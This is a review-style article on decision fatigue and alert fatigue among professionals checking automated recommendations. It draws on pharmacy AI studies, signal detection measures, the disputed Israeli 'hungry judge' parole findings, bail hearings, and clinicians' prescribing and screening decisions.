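# Decision fatigue and alert fatigue in professionals reviewing automated recommendations

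## What reviewing automated recommendations involves and how its quality is measured

Many professionals check recommendations made by software. A pharmacist compares a photograph of a filled vial with a reference picture of the drug, while a program displays its prediction of whether the pills match. Radiologists read scans on which an AI tool has marked suspicious regions. Doctors check a language model's draft replies to patients. In each case the professional can accept or reject the software's output, and a common worry is that people do this less carefully as a shift goes on. Overlapping names for such a decline include decision fatigue, alert fatigue and automation complacency.

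The quality of this checking matters partly because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of that oversight as error detection, which means identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it.

The work can be very repetitive, as it is in pharmacies. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that the average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and that pharmacists spend between 30% and 48% of their time verifying medications. In the paper's own experiment, 30 pharmacists checked 100 vials with an AI's advice and 100 without it. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's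 imprint, colour, shape and score mark matched, while the other half also saw a chart of the model's confidence.

### The four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Recommendation is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

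The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. "Rejects" refers to the recommendation, not the vial, so a pharmacist who dispenses a vial against the AI's advice has rejected the recommendation.

In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists with the plain display followed 99.2% of the right recommendations to dispense and 91.8% of the right recommendations to withhold. They overruled 76.7% of the wrong recommendations to dispense and 81.2% of the wrong recommendations to withhold. Overall, they caught about 81% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 3% of the right ones. The two kinds of missed error have very different consequences, since a good vial wrongly withheld has to be checked again, while a bad one wrongly dispensed gives a patient the wrong drug.

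The more dangerous kind of error, in which the AI approved a misfilled vial, was also rare in the experiment. Each pharmacist saw only two such vials. Pharmacists without the confidence chart caught 23 of 30 (76.7%), and those with it caught 25 of 30 (83.3%). Lester and colleagues describe the chart as a safeguard against this kind of bad advice, but a difference of two decisions is weak evidence for that.

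A catch rate also needs something to compare it with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the study, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps. While the AI was right 90% of the time, people using it were right 81% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy. Once the AI became unreliable, people using it did better than the AI alone, but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice.

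### The easiest response depends on the interface

An override is when a reviewer dismisses an alert or decides against a recommendation. When an alert is interruptive, overriding it takes the least effort. For example, if a doctor orders a drug and a warning about an interaction appears, the doctor can dismiss it with one click and continue with the order. Acting on the warning means cancelling the order and looking for another drug.

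Accepting a prefilled recommendation takes less effort than disagreeing with it. When a language model has drafted a reply to a patient, the doctor can accept it by pressing send, while disagreeing takes reading, thought and typing. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested this with primary care physicians and drafts that contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary by the clinical reference service epocrates. On average, they missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The gap between the two figures suggests that physicians often edited a draft without correcting the error, so an edit doesn't prove that the physician read the draft carefully.

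The same software can be used with either kind of interface. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, gave pharmacists one pill-checking model with two interfaces. One showed the AI's assessment before the pharmacist decided, so pharmacists could save effort by agreeing with it. The other showed advice only if the pharmacist's answer conflicted with the AI's, in a message that ended "Confirm or change your response." Pharmacists could then save effort by confirming their first answer, which overrode the AI.

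If tired people drift towards whatever is easiest, a tired doctor will override more alerts and also correct fewer drafts. Fatigue can therefore mean more rejections or fewer, and a researcher can attribute either pattern to it. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, criticise the decision fatigue literature on these grounds, arguing that the direction of the effect is seldom obvious beforehand and easy to explain afterwards. For a fair test, researchers have to specify which response is easiest before anyone looks at the data.

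A high override rate is weak evidence of careless checking unless one also knows the alerts' positive predictive value, the share of them that point to a real problem. A doctor who dismisses every alert rejects all the false alarms but also ignores every real danger. If 5 alerts in 100 are real, that doctor is right 95 times and wrong 5 times.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory is the usual way to distinguish between two reasons a catch rate can fall. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

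A simple model assumes that each recommendation seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects those above some threshold. Wrong recommendations seem more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some right ones look odd. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average suspiciousness of wrong and right recommendations, in units of the spread within each group. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence the reviewer requires before rejecting.

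Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and F the share of right ones. If the two groups have equal spread, the standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses to study when language models act, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes about 0.52 and 10% becomes about −1.28. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to reject.

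Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A fresh reviewer rejects 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. The hit rate H is 70% and the false-alarm rate F is 10%, so d′ is about 1.81 (0.524 + 1.282). Later in the day, the same reviewer catches only 25 of the 50 wrong ones. Interpreting that drop requires knowing how many of the 950 right ones the reviewer now rejects.

| | Wrong ones rejected (of 50) | Right ones rejected (of 950) | d′ | c | Mistakes in all |
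|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | 35 | 95 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 110 |
| Later, changed criterion | 25 | 38 | 1.75 | 0.88 | 63 |
| Later, lost sensitivity | 25 | 95 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 120 |

The catch rate is 50% in both of the following cases. If the reviewer now rejects 38 of the right recommendations, d′ has hardly changed. The reviewer can still tell right recommendations from wrong ones about as well as before, but wants more evidence before objecting. If the reviewer still rejects 95 right ones, d′ has dropped to 1.28 and the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. The value of c rises in this case too, because the formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups, which shifts when the groups move closer together.

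With the changed criterion, shown in the last column, the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than when fresh, 63 instead of 110. The reviewer misses 10 more errors but makes 57 fewer false rejections, so the change does harm overall only if a missed error is more than 5.7 times as harmful as a false rejection. In a pharmacy it may well be. With the lost sensitivity, the reviewer also misses 10 more errors, but with no drop in false rejections to offset them.

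A criterion can also shift for reasons other than tiredness. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) lists instructions, rewards and signal frequency among the things experimenters use to shift it. A reviewer who finds in the morning that the software is nearly always right has good reason to object less in the afternoon.

Skinner and Giesbrecht also note that if someone almost never makes a false rejection to begin with, their false rejection rate has no room to fall, so a change of criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity. Another difficulty is that good software makes few errors for reviewers to catch. The pill-checking model that Lester and colleagues used is right about 98.5% of the time, so 1,000 vials would give only about 15 errors. The researchers picked images that lowered its accuracy to 79%, which makes the catch rate measurable but also gives people a reason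 to be more suspicious than they would be at work. Their criterion in such an experiment may therefore differ from the one they use on the job.

Even rested reviewers may be poor at telling right advice from wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgments from 10 datasets, in fields from skin cancer to fake videos. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.43, though they cover only cases in which person and AI disagreed, and many of the participants were not professionals. Berger and colleagues count following right advice as a hit, which reverses the labels used above. Reversing the labels leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so criteria from different studies are directly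 comparable only if the studies label hits the same way.

### What changes as a shift goes on

"Later in the shift" can stand for at least five different things:

- Time on task is how long a person has worked without a break.
- The number of decisions is how many cases the person has already judged, which may be few or many in the same two hours.
- The hour of the day is the time on the clock, whenever the person started.
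- Workload at the moment is how much is waiting and how fast the person has to go.
- Sleepiness depends on how long the person has been awake, how well they slept and their body clock. A nurse can be sleepy in the first minute of a night shift.

Andersson and colleagues define decision fatigue by the making of decisions, whereas *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* ties it to how long someone works without a break.

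In an ordinary workplace, the time of day, hours worked and number of calls handled rise together. A nurse who starts at seven every morning and handles ten calls an hour without a break has always worked four hours and taken 40 calls by eleven o'clock. If the nurse's judgment changes, no statistical method can identify which of the three explains it. Records help only where the three vary separately, such as when there are staggered starts, breaks at varying times or uneven demand.

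Cases also change over the day. After exploring 203,100 judgments by telephone nurses in Sweden, Andersson and colleagues stopped using the hour of the day as a measure of fatigue, because the mix of patients and the severity of their problems varied with the hour. They instead used periods when morning and afternoon shifts overlapped, which let them compare nurses who had worked for hours with nurses who had just started. Scheduling can create a similar problem. If a clinic books its routine patients last, doctors will seem to become less thorough in the afternoon.

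Reviewers who make more decisions per shift have more chances to make a mistake, so errors per shift can rise with workload even if the error rate per decision does not. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* describes a study of hospital pharmacists in Houston that found 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 orders and 11.11 above 400. Using the middle of each of the first two ranges, the rate per 10,000 orders rises from about 1.7 to about 2.8, and above 400 orders it is no higher than 2.8. The remaining increase could come from hurry, the number of decisions or something else about busy days. The study's record, *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, adds that the errors came from a voluntary reporting system, so the figures leave out any that nobody noticed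 or reported.

Reviews can spread the confusion about timing. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) draws ten causes from 23 articles. One of them, "duration of decisions (time of the day)", merges findings about the hour, the point in the shift and the length of the decision period. According to the review, the ten should be treated as associations rather than confirmed causes.

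Experiments can control most of this, but not automatically. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI's reliability fell in the same sequence for every participant, so it always fell as time on task rose. However, half of the participants also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of those first answers showed no clear decline over the 40 recordings. Tiredness is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in the accuracy of their final answers.

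### The main terms

- Decision fatigue is the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row shifts later decisions toward easier or default options.
- Mental fatigue is the tiredness and unwillingness to exert effort that follow prolonged demanding mental work.
- Ego depletion is the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource that earlier use runs down.
- The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals during sustained monitoring, often within the first half hour.
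- Alert fatigue is a reduced response to alerts because there are too many, too few are useful, or they repeat.
- Automation complacency is too little monitoring of an automated system that has usually been right.
- Automation bias is following automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.
- Approval fatigue is granting permission requests with little or no examination after many such requests.

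Some of these can occur without tiredness, despite their names. A well-rested doctor who learned last month that most alerts are useless can show alert fatigue at the start of a shift.

### Reading the statistics

Studies of these effects mostly report their results in one of three forms. The first is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). If rested reviewers catch 80% of errors on average, tired ones catch 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, d is 0.5. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen's d differs from d′, which describes how well a reviewer separates right from wrong recommendations.

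An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two conditions. The fresh reviewer in the example above caught 35 errors and missed 15, so the odds of catching an error were 35/15, or 2.33. The later reviewer caught 25 and missed 25, so the odds were 1. The odds ratio is 1/2.33, or 0.43, although the catch rate fell by less than a third, from 70% to 50%. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference between two rates when the event is common, and are close to the ratio of the rates when it is rare.

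A Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Andersson and colleagues took a value above 10 as conclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect, which is useful when the dispute is over whether an effect exists. But its value depends on how large an effect researchers assume under the rival hypothesis. If they allow for very large effects, a small but real one can count as evidence for none.

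## Decision fatigue in judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a food break. The result became famous as the "hungry judge" effect. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reports that the 2011 paper had more than 1,400 citations by October 2021. It also notes that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had edited the 2011 paper for its journal, retold the result in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Other researchers dispute that fatigue explains the pattern, and some doubt that fatigue could produce it.

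### The Israeli parole study

The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with advice from a criminologist and a social worker. About 78% of the cases were parole requests, and in the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for different terms, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device. A late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions, and the judge decided when to eat.

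The researchers counted a ruling as favourable if the judge accepted the request. They counted postponements as rejections, because a postponement leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. Postponements made up almost half of all rejections. By this count, the judges rejected 64% of requests.

Danziger and colleagues suggest that repeated rulings deplete a judge's mental resources, as the theory of ego depletion predicts, and that a depleted judge defaults to the status quo by denying the request. They think rejection was the easier choice because unfavourable rulings took less time than favourable ones (an average of 5.21 minutes against 7.37) and had shorter written verdicts (an average of 47 words against about 90).

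The researchers also tried to find out whether the number of decisions or the time spent sitting mattered more. When they included both the number of cases and the minutes elapsed in one regression, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This may mean that making decisions was the cause, but the two measures had a correlation of 0.72, so the regression could not separate their effects well. The researchers also could not separate the effect of food from that of rest, because every break included a meal.

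The pattern could arise simply because weaker cases came last, so the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonments, months served, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, and the judge. The first case in each session still had better odds than later ones. All eight judges were more favourable at the start of sessions than at the end.

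Danziger and colleagues also argue that nobody could have arranged the order of cases to produce this result. The judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. The order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The people involved also seemed unaware of the pattern. None of the 23 lawyers surveyed named case order as an influence on rulings, and 15 of 16 board members thought it made no difference.

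The famous graph, which covers the first 95% of the data from each session, exaggerates the usual drop. Few sessions had a twelfth or thirteenth case, so the last points on the curve are based on few rulings. In their supplement, the researchers report that the drop is about 45 percentage points, not 65, with only 80% of the cases in each session.

The study shows that judges granted parole less often as a session went on. Nobody knows which of these prisoners should have been paroled, so the study can't show whether the judges became worse at telling good candidates from bad ones.

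### Case order and lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal in 2011. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the order of cases was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. About a third of prisoners had no lawyer, and they succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one, according to a passage from the reply quoted by Chatziathanasiou. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

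If so, rejections would be more common before breaks even if judges never tired. But the difference in success rates is too small to explain the whole pattern. If every session began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones, the success rate would fall by 20 points, from 35% to 15%, which is less than half of even the 45-point drop.

Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they had added legal representation to their regressions. They also denied that cases were grouped by prison, though they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They said lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter. However, Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the effect became smaller after accounting for lawyers. Their explanation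 of the case order is also incomplete, because a lawyer's arrival time cannot determine when the board hears a prisoner who has no lawyer.

### Is the effect too large?

Glöckner, a social psychologist, calculated how large the effect would be if it were purely psychological. A fall in the success rate from 65% to 5% gives an odds ratio of about 35 (65/35 divided by 5/95). A standard conversion divides the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by about 1.81, which gives a Cohen's d of 1.96.

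The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued in a 2017 blog post, *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, that no plausible mental process is strong enough to produce the reported effect. The difference in height between young Dutch men and women, about 13 centimetres, has an effect size (d) of 2. Even the tendency of juries to reach the verdict that most jurors favoured at the start has a d of only 1.62. If hunger affected people as much as the finding implies, Lakens wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Schools would not teach before lunch, and driving at that hour would be illegal. He concluded that the finding should be dismissed unless its authors could explain how a psychological mechanism could produce it.

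The smaller drop in the supplement, from 65% to 20%, partly addresses this. It has an odds ratio of about 7.4 and a d of about 1.1. Danziger and colleagues also suggest that the usual drop may have been mild enough for the board members to overlook. But a d of 1.1 is still very large, and far above the laboratory estimates for ego depletion that Glöckner cites, which are at most 0.25 after correction for publication bias. Lakens's argument is therefore good evidence that fatigue was not the only cause, but a weaker reason to ignore the records altogether, since scheduling could have added to a modest effect of fatigue.

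### A simulated judge who never tires

Glöckner then tested whether sensible time management could produce the same curve. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable cases took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real hearings, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The simulated judge makes no errors and has 60 minutes per session. She can tell roughly how long the next case will take, and if it would run past the hour, she takes her break and starts the next session with that case.

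If a judge has five minutes left, only 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible next cases | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Cases that fit into five minutes | 43 | 294 | 13% |
| Cases that wait until after the break | 317 | 346 | 48% |

Just before the break, only about 13% of the cases she hears end favourably, although she is no more tired and no less fair than before. The cases she puts off are favourable more often than average, so the favourable share jumps at the start of the next session. With 15 minutes left, almost every case fits, and the share is back to about 36%.

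The 13% depends on how much case lengths vary. The standard deviation in the real hearings was about 5 minutes, and the same calculation with that value gives about 27%, a much gentler fall. However, Glöckner reports that he reached similar conclusions with a more realistic, skewed distribution of case lengths.

A bigger question is whether the real judges could guess the length of the next case. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about it in advance. Glöckner replies that a rough cue, such as the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer, would be enough.

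Glöckner also simulated a judge without foresight, who stops only after a case has run past the time limit. This rule alone produced no decline in the share of favourable rulings. He then added two features of the original study: a slight tendency for similar rulings to follow each other, and the removal of the last 5% of cases in each session. With these added, the favourable share fell by about 15 points. The case that runs past the limit tends to be long, so it is often favourable, and the trimming often removes it.

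Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much the judges could foresee. He accepts that time management can't explain everything. His simulated sessions started at about 45% favourable, compared with 65% for the real judges, who were also lenient first thing in the morning, when there was probably no postponed case waiting. The simulation shows that much of the curve could arise without fatigue, but not that these judges planned their sessions this way.

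### Do favourable rulings tire judges more?

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, accepted that the case order was random and used the original data to test the proposed explanation. If granting a request drains a judge more than rejecting one, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next.

They found the opposite. In their main model, each additional case in a session lowered the log odds of a favourable ruling by 0.42, while each earlier favourable ruling in that session raised them by 0.36. The next prisoner's odds therefore fell by about a third after a rejection, but by only about 6% after a favourable ruling. If these falls measure depletion, rejections tired the judges more than favourable rulings did, even though rejections were supposedly the easier decisions.

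Differences between judges could create a false result of this kind. If one judge stays lenient for longer than the others, a long run of favourable rulings is more likely when that judge is sitting. In a model that treats all judges alike, this would look like an effect of the earlier rulings. Daljord and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect for each judge. Earlier favourable rulings raised the chance of another for five of the eight judges, clearly so for two. Only one judge showed all three patterns the theory predicts: a decline within sessions, a recovery after breaks and a lower chance of success after favourable rulings. With about 140 rulings per judge, most of these estimates were imprecise.

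In 2011, Danziger and colleagues noticed that favourable rulings tended to follow one another. They used this to reject the idea that judges had a daily quota of favourable rulings, since a judge who had nearly filled a quota would become stricter. The finding also counts against their own explanation, decision fatigue.

Daljord and colleagues leave open the possibility that making any decision is tiring, whatever the outcome. But they warn that this is hard to test, because general fatigue could make a judge more or less willing to grant parole.

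### New records from the same parole boards

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original authors, analysed new records from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The records covered 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Judges granted about 60% of requests early in a session and around 30% late in it. After controls, each later position in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The team calls this substantially smaller than the original effect, and suggests that one reason may be that the 2011 study left out the last 5% of cases.

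The new data support Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's claim about lawyers, but suggest that lawyers explain little of the decline. Prisoners among the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of only about 3 points in the chance of parole between early and late cases.

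Meier and colleagues also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges saved long cases for after the break, cases early in a session should be longer than late ones, but case length barely changed with position. When the team left out the first three or the last three cases of each session, the decline shrank but did not disappear. Time management may therefore have contributed, but it was probably not the main cause.

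The order of the cases is still a weak point. In 2011 the researchers said it depended on when the lawyers arrived. In 2025 they reported that, according to officials, the Israel Prison Service had set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers got stuck in traffic. A random order would not have put so many more represented prisoners near the front. Whatever else influenced the order could also have influenced things the team could not measure, such as whether a prisoner faced further charges. The team estimates that these hidden differences would have to matter more than three times as much as the measured ones to explain away the decline.

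The 2025 paper was mainly about reoffending, so it is one of the few studies with any evidence on whether late decisions were worse. Prisoners who appeared later in a session were more likely to return to prison after release, by about 1 percentage point for each position. Meier and colleagues conclude that early release reduces reoffending. If so, some of the late refusals were mistakes, judged by their effect on reoffending.

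### Bail decisions in an American city

The largest court study, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), found much less decision fatigue. It examined 96,318 arraignments, the first hearings after an arrest, before 41 judges in a large American city. At each hearing, the judge either released the defendant without conditions or imposed some restriction, usually bail. Most defendants could not pay at the hearing, so setting bail generally meant jail. The judges worked either a day shift with a lunch break or an evening shift with a dinner break.

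These judges' release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning, which could suggest that they too were tiring, but the mix of cases, including the share of felonies, changed over the same hours. After Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the defendant's record, the charge, the judge and other details, the release rate fell by about 6 points both between 10am and 1pm and between 6pm and 9:15pm. It stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

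Release rates did not visibly change after meals. In the half hour after lunch, judges released 0.5 percentage points more defendants than in the half hour before it (95% confidence interval −2 to 3 points). The interval rules out a jump close to the size of the one in the Israeli data. The comparison around dinner also showed no change, but it is less informative because some judges seem to have worked through the break.

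The study was limited because Shroff and Vamvourellis had only a sample of the hearings. They could not count how many cases a judge had already decided, so they used the time of day within each session instead. Hearings were also short, and judges who rely on a few simple cues may have little to tire them. The authors still think decision fatigue is real because other careful field studies have found it, but they find the depletion theories less convincing. Which judge a defendant got mattered more than the time of the hearing. Even among very similar cases, the standard deviation in release rates between judges was almost 10 percentage points.

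### Agreement with prosecutors

The Israeli judges received advice from a criminologist and a social worker, but the researchers did not analyse whether judges followed it more often as a session went on. Shroff and Vamvourellis tested a similar question using 39,157 of the arraignments, for which they knew what the prosecutor had requested. They reasoned that a tired judge might go along with the request, so agreement would rise during a session and drop after a break.

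After adjustment for the type of case, judges agreed with prosecutors' requests at about the same rate throughout each session. Prosecutors asked for release in 23% of cases, and judges agreed in 99% of those cases. Prosecutors asked for bail in 76% of cases, and judges set bail in 57% of those cases.

The evidence around lunch is less precise. Agreement was 2.7 percentage points lower in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before. This is the direction expected from fatigue, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2, so a small effect is still possible. The result also does not fit well with the 6-point drop in releases. Most requests were for bail, so a judge who releases fewer people should usually agree with prosecutors more often, unless the prosecutors' requests also changed during the session.

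This is the court finding most similar to the review of automated recommendations, because a professional accepts or rejects many proposals in a row from someone else. The parole studies differ because they compare granted requests with refused ones and do not measure whether judges accepted advice.

A judge, however, usually hears a defence lawyer argue against the prosecutor's request, and so doesn't have to look for objections. A pharmacist who checks an AI's prediction has nobody arguing the other side. The judges also turned down more than 40% of requests for bail, so they had little reason to assume that the next request would be right. By contrast, the pill-checking model that Lester and colleagues used is almost always right in normal use, which makes it far more tempting to stop checking.

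It is also unclear whether agreeing was the easiest response. Even when judges set bail, they rarely chose the amount the prosecutor wanted, so they still had to choose a figure themselves. Prosecutors may have tired during the session as well. Most importantly, nobody knows which requests were wrong, so a catch rate can't be calculated.

### Smaller court studies

Studies of other courts give mixed results. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, looked at all traffic cases in Pulaski County, Arkansas, in 2019 and 2020. In arraignments, judges were less likely to dismiss charges at the end of a session than at the beginning, but trials showed no such pattern. Hemrajani and Hobert suggest that the effects of fatigue may depend on the context. The difference might also arise if cases were ordered differently in arraignments and trials.

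In *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) studied 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey jurisdictions, measuring fatigue by case order and session length. One judge engaged less with the hearings as fatigue increased, and fatigue also affected the amount of bail both judges set. But according to Shroff and Vamvourellis, whose own result was similar, there was no evidence that fatigue changed how often judges departed from the prosecutor's recommendation. However, 284 hearings are too few to rule out a modest change.

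The pattern was reversed in one court. Meier and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Plonsky and colleagues in which asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day, were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. Five cases may be too few to tire a judge, but the result shows that case order can be related to decisions in ways that fatigue would not predict.

### The hungry judge as an argument for AI

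Supporters of AI in the courts often cite the Israeli study, because software looks better by comparison if a prisoner's freedom depends on when the judge last ate. Critics worry that software such as COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, may be biased. In 2017 the economist Jennifer Doleac answered that judges are biased too, citing as an example that their decisions are far less favourable just before lunch.

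Chatziathanasiou argues that the study can't support this conclusion. Deciding whether to introduce a decision aid means comparing its risks, such as biased software and judges who trust it too much, with the faults of the present system, and exaggerating a fault distorts the comparison. If Israel had handed such decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he writes, it would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also worries about public trust in the courts, and notes that far-right populists in Germany have cited the hungry judge effect to demand less money for judges and harsher sentences.

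Chatziathanasiou concludes that there is no hungry judge effect, which goes further than the evidence, though he does not claim that judges are free of bias or that decision aids are useless. Glöckner says his own explanation covers only part of the pattern, and the 2025 data show a smaller decline that neither lawyers nor time management fully explains. Chatziathanasiou's advice not to base policy on a single disputed study is sound whether or not the effect exists. It applies equally to people who cite the hungry judge for the opposite purpose, as proof that humans tire too easily to supervise AI.

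## Decision fatigue in clinicians

Much of the recent research on decision fatigue comes from medicine. Clinicians make many similar decisions every day, and electronic records record the time of each one. Several studies have found that clinicians' choices change as a session goes on. However, a Swedish study that ruled out some common alternative explanations found little or no change.

To show that clinicians' decisions have become worse and not just different, researchers need a standard for the right decision, such as a clinical guideline. If a surgeon books fewer operations late in a session, the late patients may be missing operations they need, or the early patients may be getting operations they don't need.

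### Antibiotics and cancer screening

In one of the best-known studies, a short 2014 paper, Jeffrey Linder and colleagues used records of 21,867 visits over 17 months to examine how often 23 primary care doctors prescribed antibiotics to adults with acute respiratory infections. HealthDay's *Docs More Likely to Prescribe Unneeded Antibiotics Later in Day* (2014) reports that about 5% more patients received antibiotics at the end of a clinic session than at the beginning. Prescribing rose during both the 8am to noon and the 1pm to 5pm sessions, according to Health Data Management's *Data Shows Docs Prescribe More Antibiotics Late in Day*.

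Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians more likely to make mistakes in the afternoon* reports a 26% increase in antibiotic prescribing between doctors' first and fourth hours of work. Overall, the doctors prescribed antibiotics for 44% of infections. If the 26% refers to odds, it would mean a rise of nearly six percentage points around that average.

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but the doctors sometimes prescribed them for viral infections such as influenza. If the extra prescriptions late in a session went to patients with viral infections, as HealthDay's headline implies, the quality of care fell.

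*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, did not find this pattern. It examined about 2 million visits by Israeli soldiers to 317 doctors, who saw an average of 29 patients a day. In 95,809 visits for upper respiratory infections, the doctors prescribed antibiotics 9.7% of the time at 8am and 8.8% at 4pm. They prescribed antibiotics far less often than the doctors in Linder's study, so there may have been fewer borderline cases for tiredness to affect.

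The military doctors' other decisions did change during the day. They granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8am and 8.0% at 4pm. They sent 2.3% of patients to an emergency department at 8am, 3.0% at noon, 2.4% after lunch and 3.0% at 4pm. Gutman and colleagues attribute these changes to decision fatigue, but they did not adjust for differences in the patients' conditions. A soldier who arrives at 4pm also has little of the working day left, so may have less need for sick leave.

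The sick leave result also fits badly with the usual explanation for why tired doctors prescribe more antibiotics, which is that giving patients what they want keeps the visit short. By that reasoning, tired doctors should also grant more sick leave.

Cancer screening provides clearer evidence of a loss of quality, because guidelines define who should be screened. *Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) covers patients due for screening at 33 primary care practices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Among 19,254 women due for breast cancer screening, clinicians ordered the test for 63.7% of those with 8am appointments, 48.7% at 11am, 56.2% at noon and about 48% at 4pm and 5pm. Among 33,468 patients due for colorectal cancer screening, the ordering rate fell from 36.5% at 8am to 23.4% at 5pm.

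Within a year, 33.2% of the women with 8am appointments had completed breast screening, compared with 17.8% of those with 5pm appointments, so clinicians did not make up for the missing orders at later visits.

Clinicians' fatigue is only one possible reason why screening is less common late in the day. Hsiang and colleagues compared appointments with the same clinician and adjusted for the patient's age, insurance and other illnesses, but this doesn't rule out other explanations. Clinicians who fall behind schedule have less time to discuss screening with their last patients, and patients with late appointments may want to go home.

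The afternoon figures fit these explanations at least as well as they fit decision fatigue. After adjustment, the odds that a clinician would order breast screening were 0.60 times as high at noon as at 8am, 0.68 times as high at 3pm and 0.49 times as high at 4pm. If every decision wore clinicians down a little, the odds should have fallen steadily during the afternoon, but they rose slightly between noon and 3pm and then dropped by 4pm.

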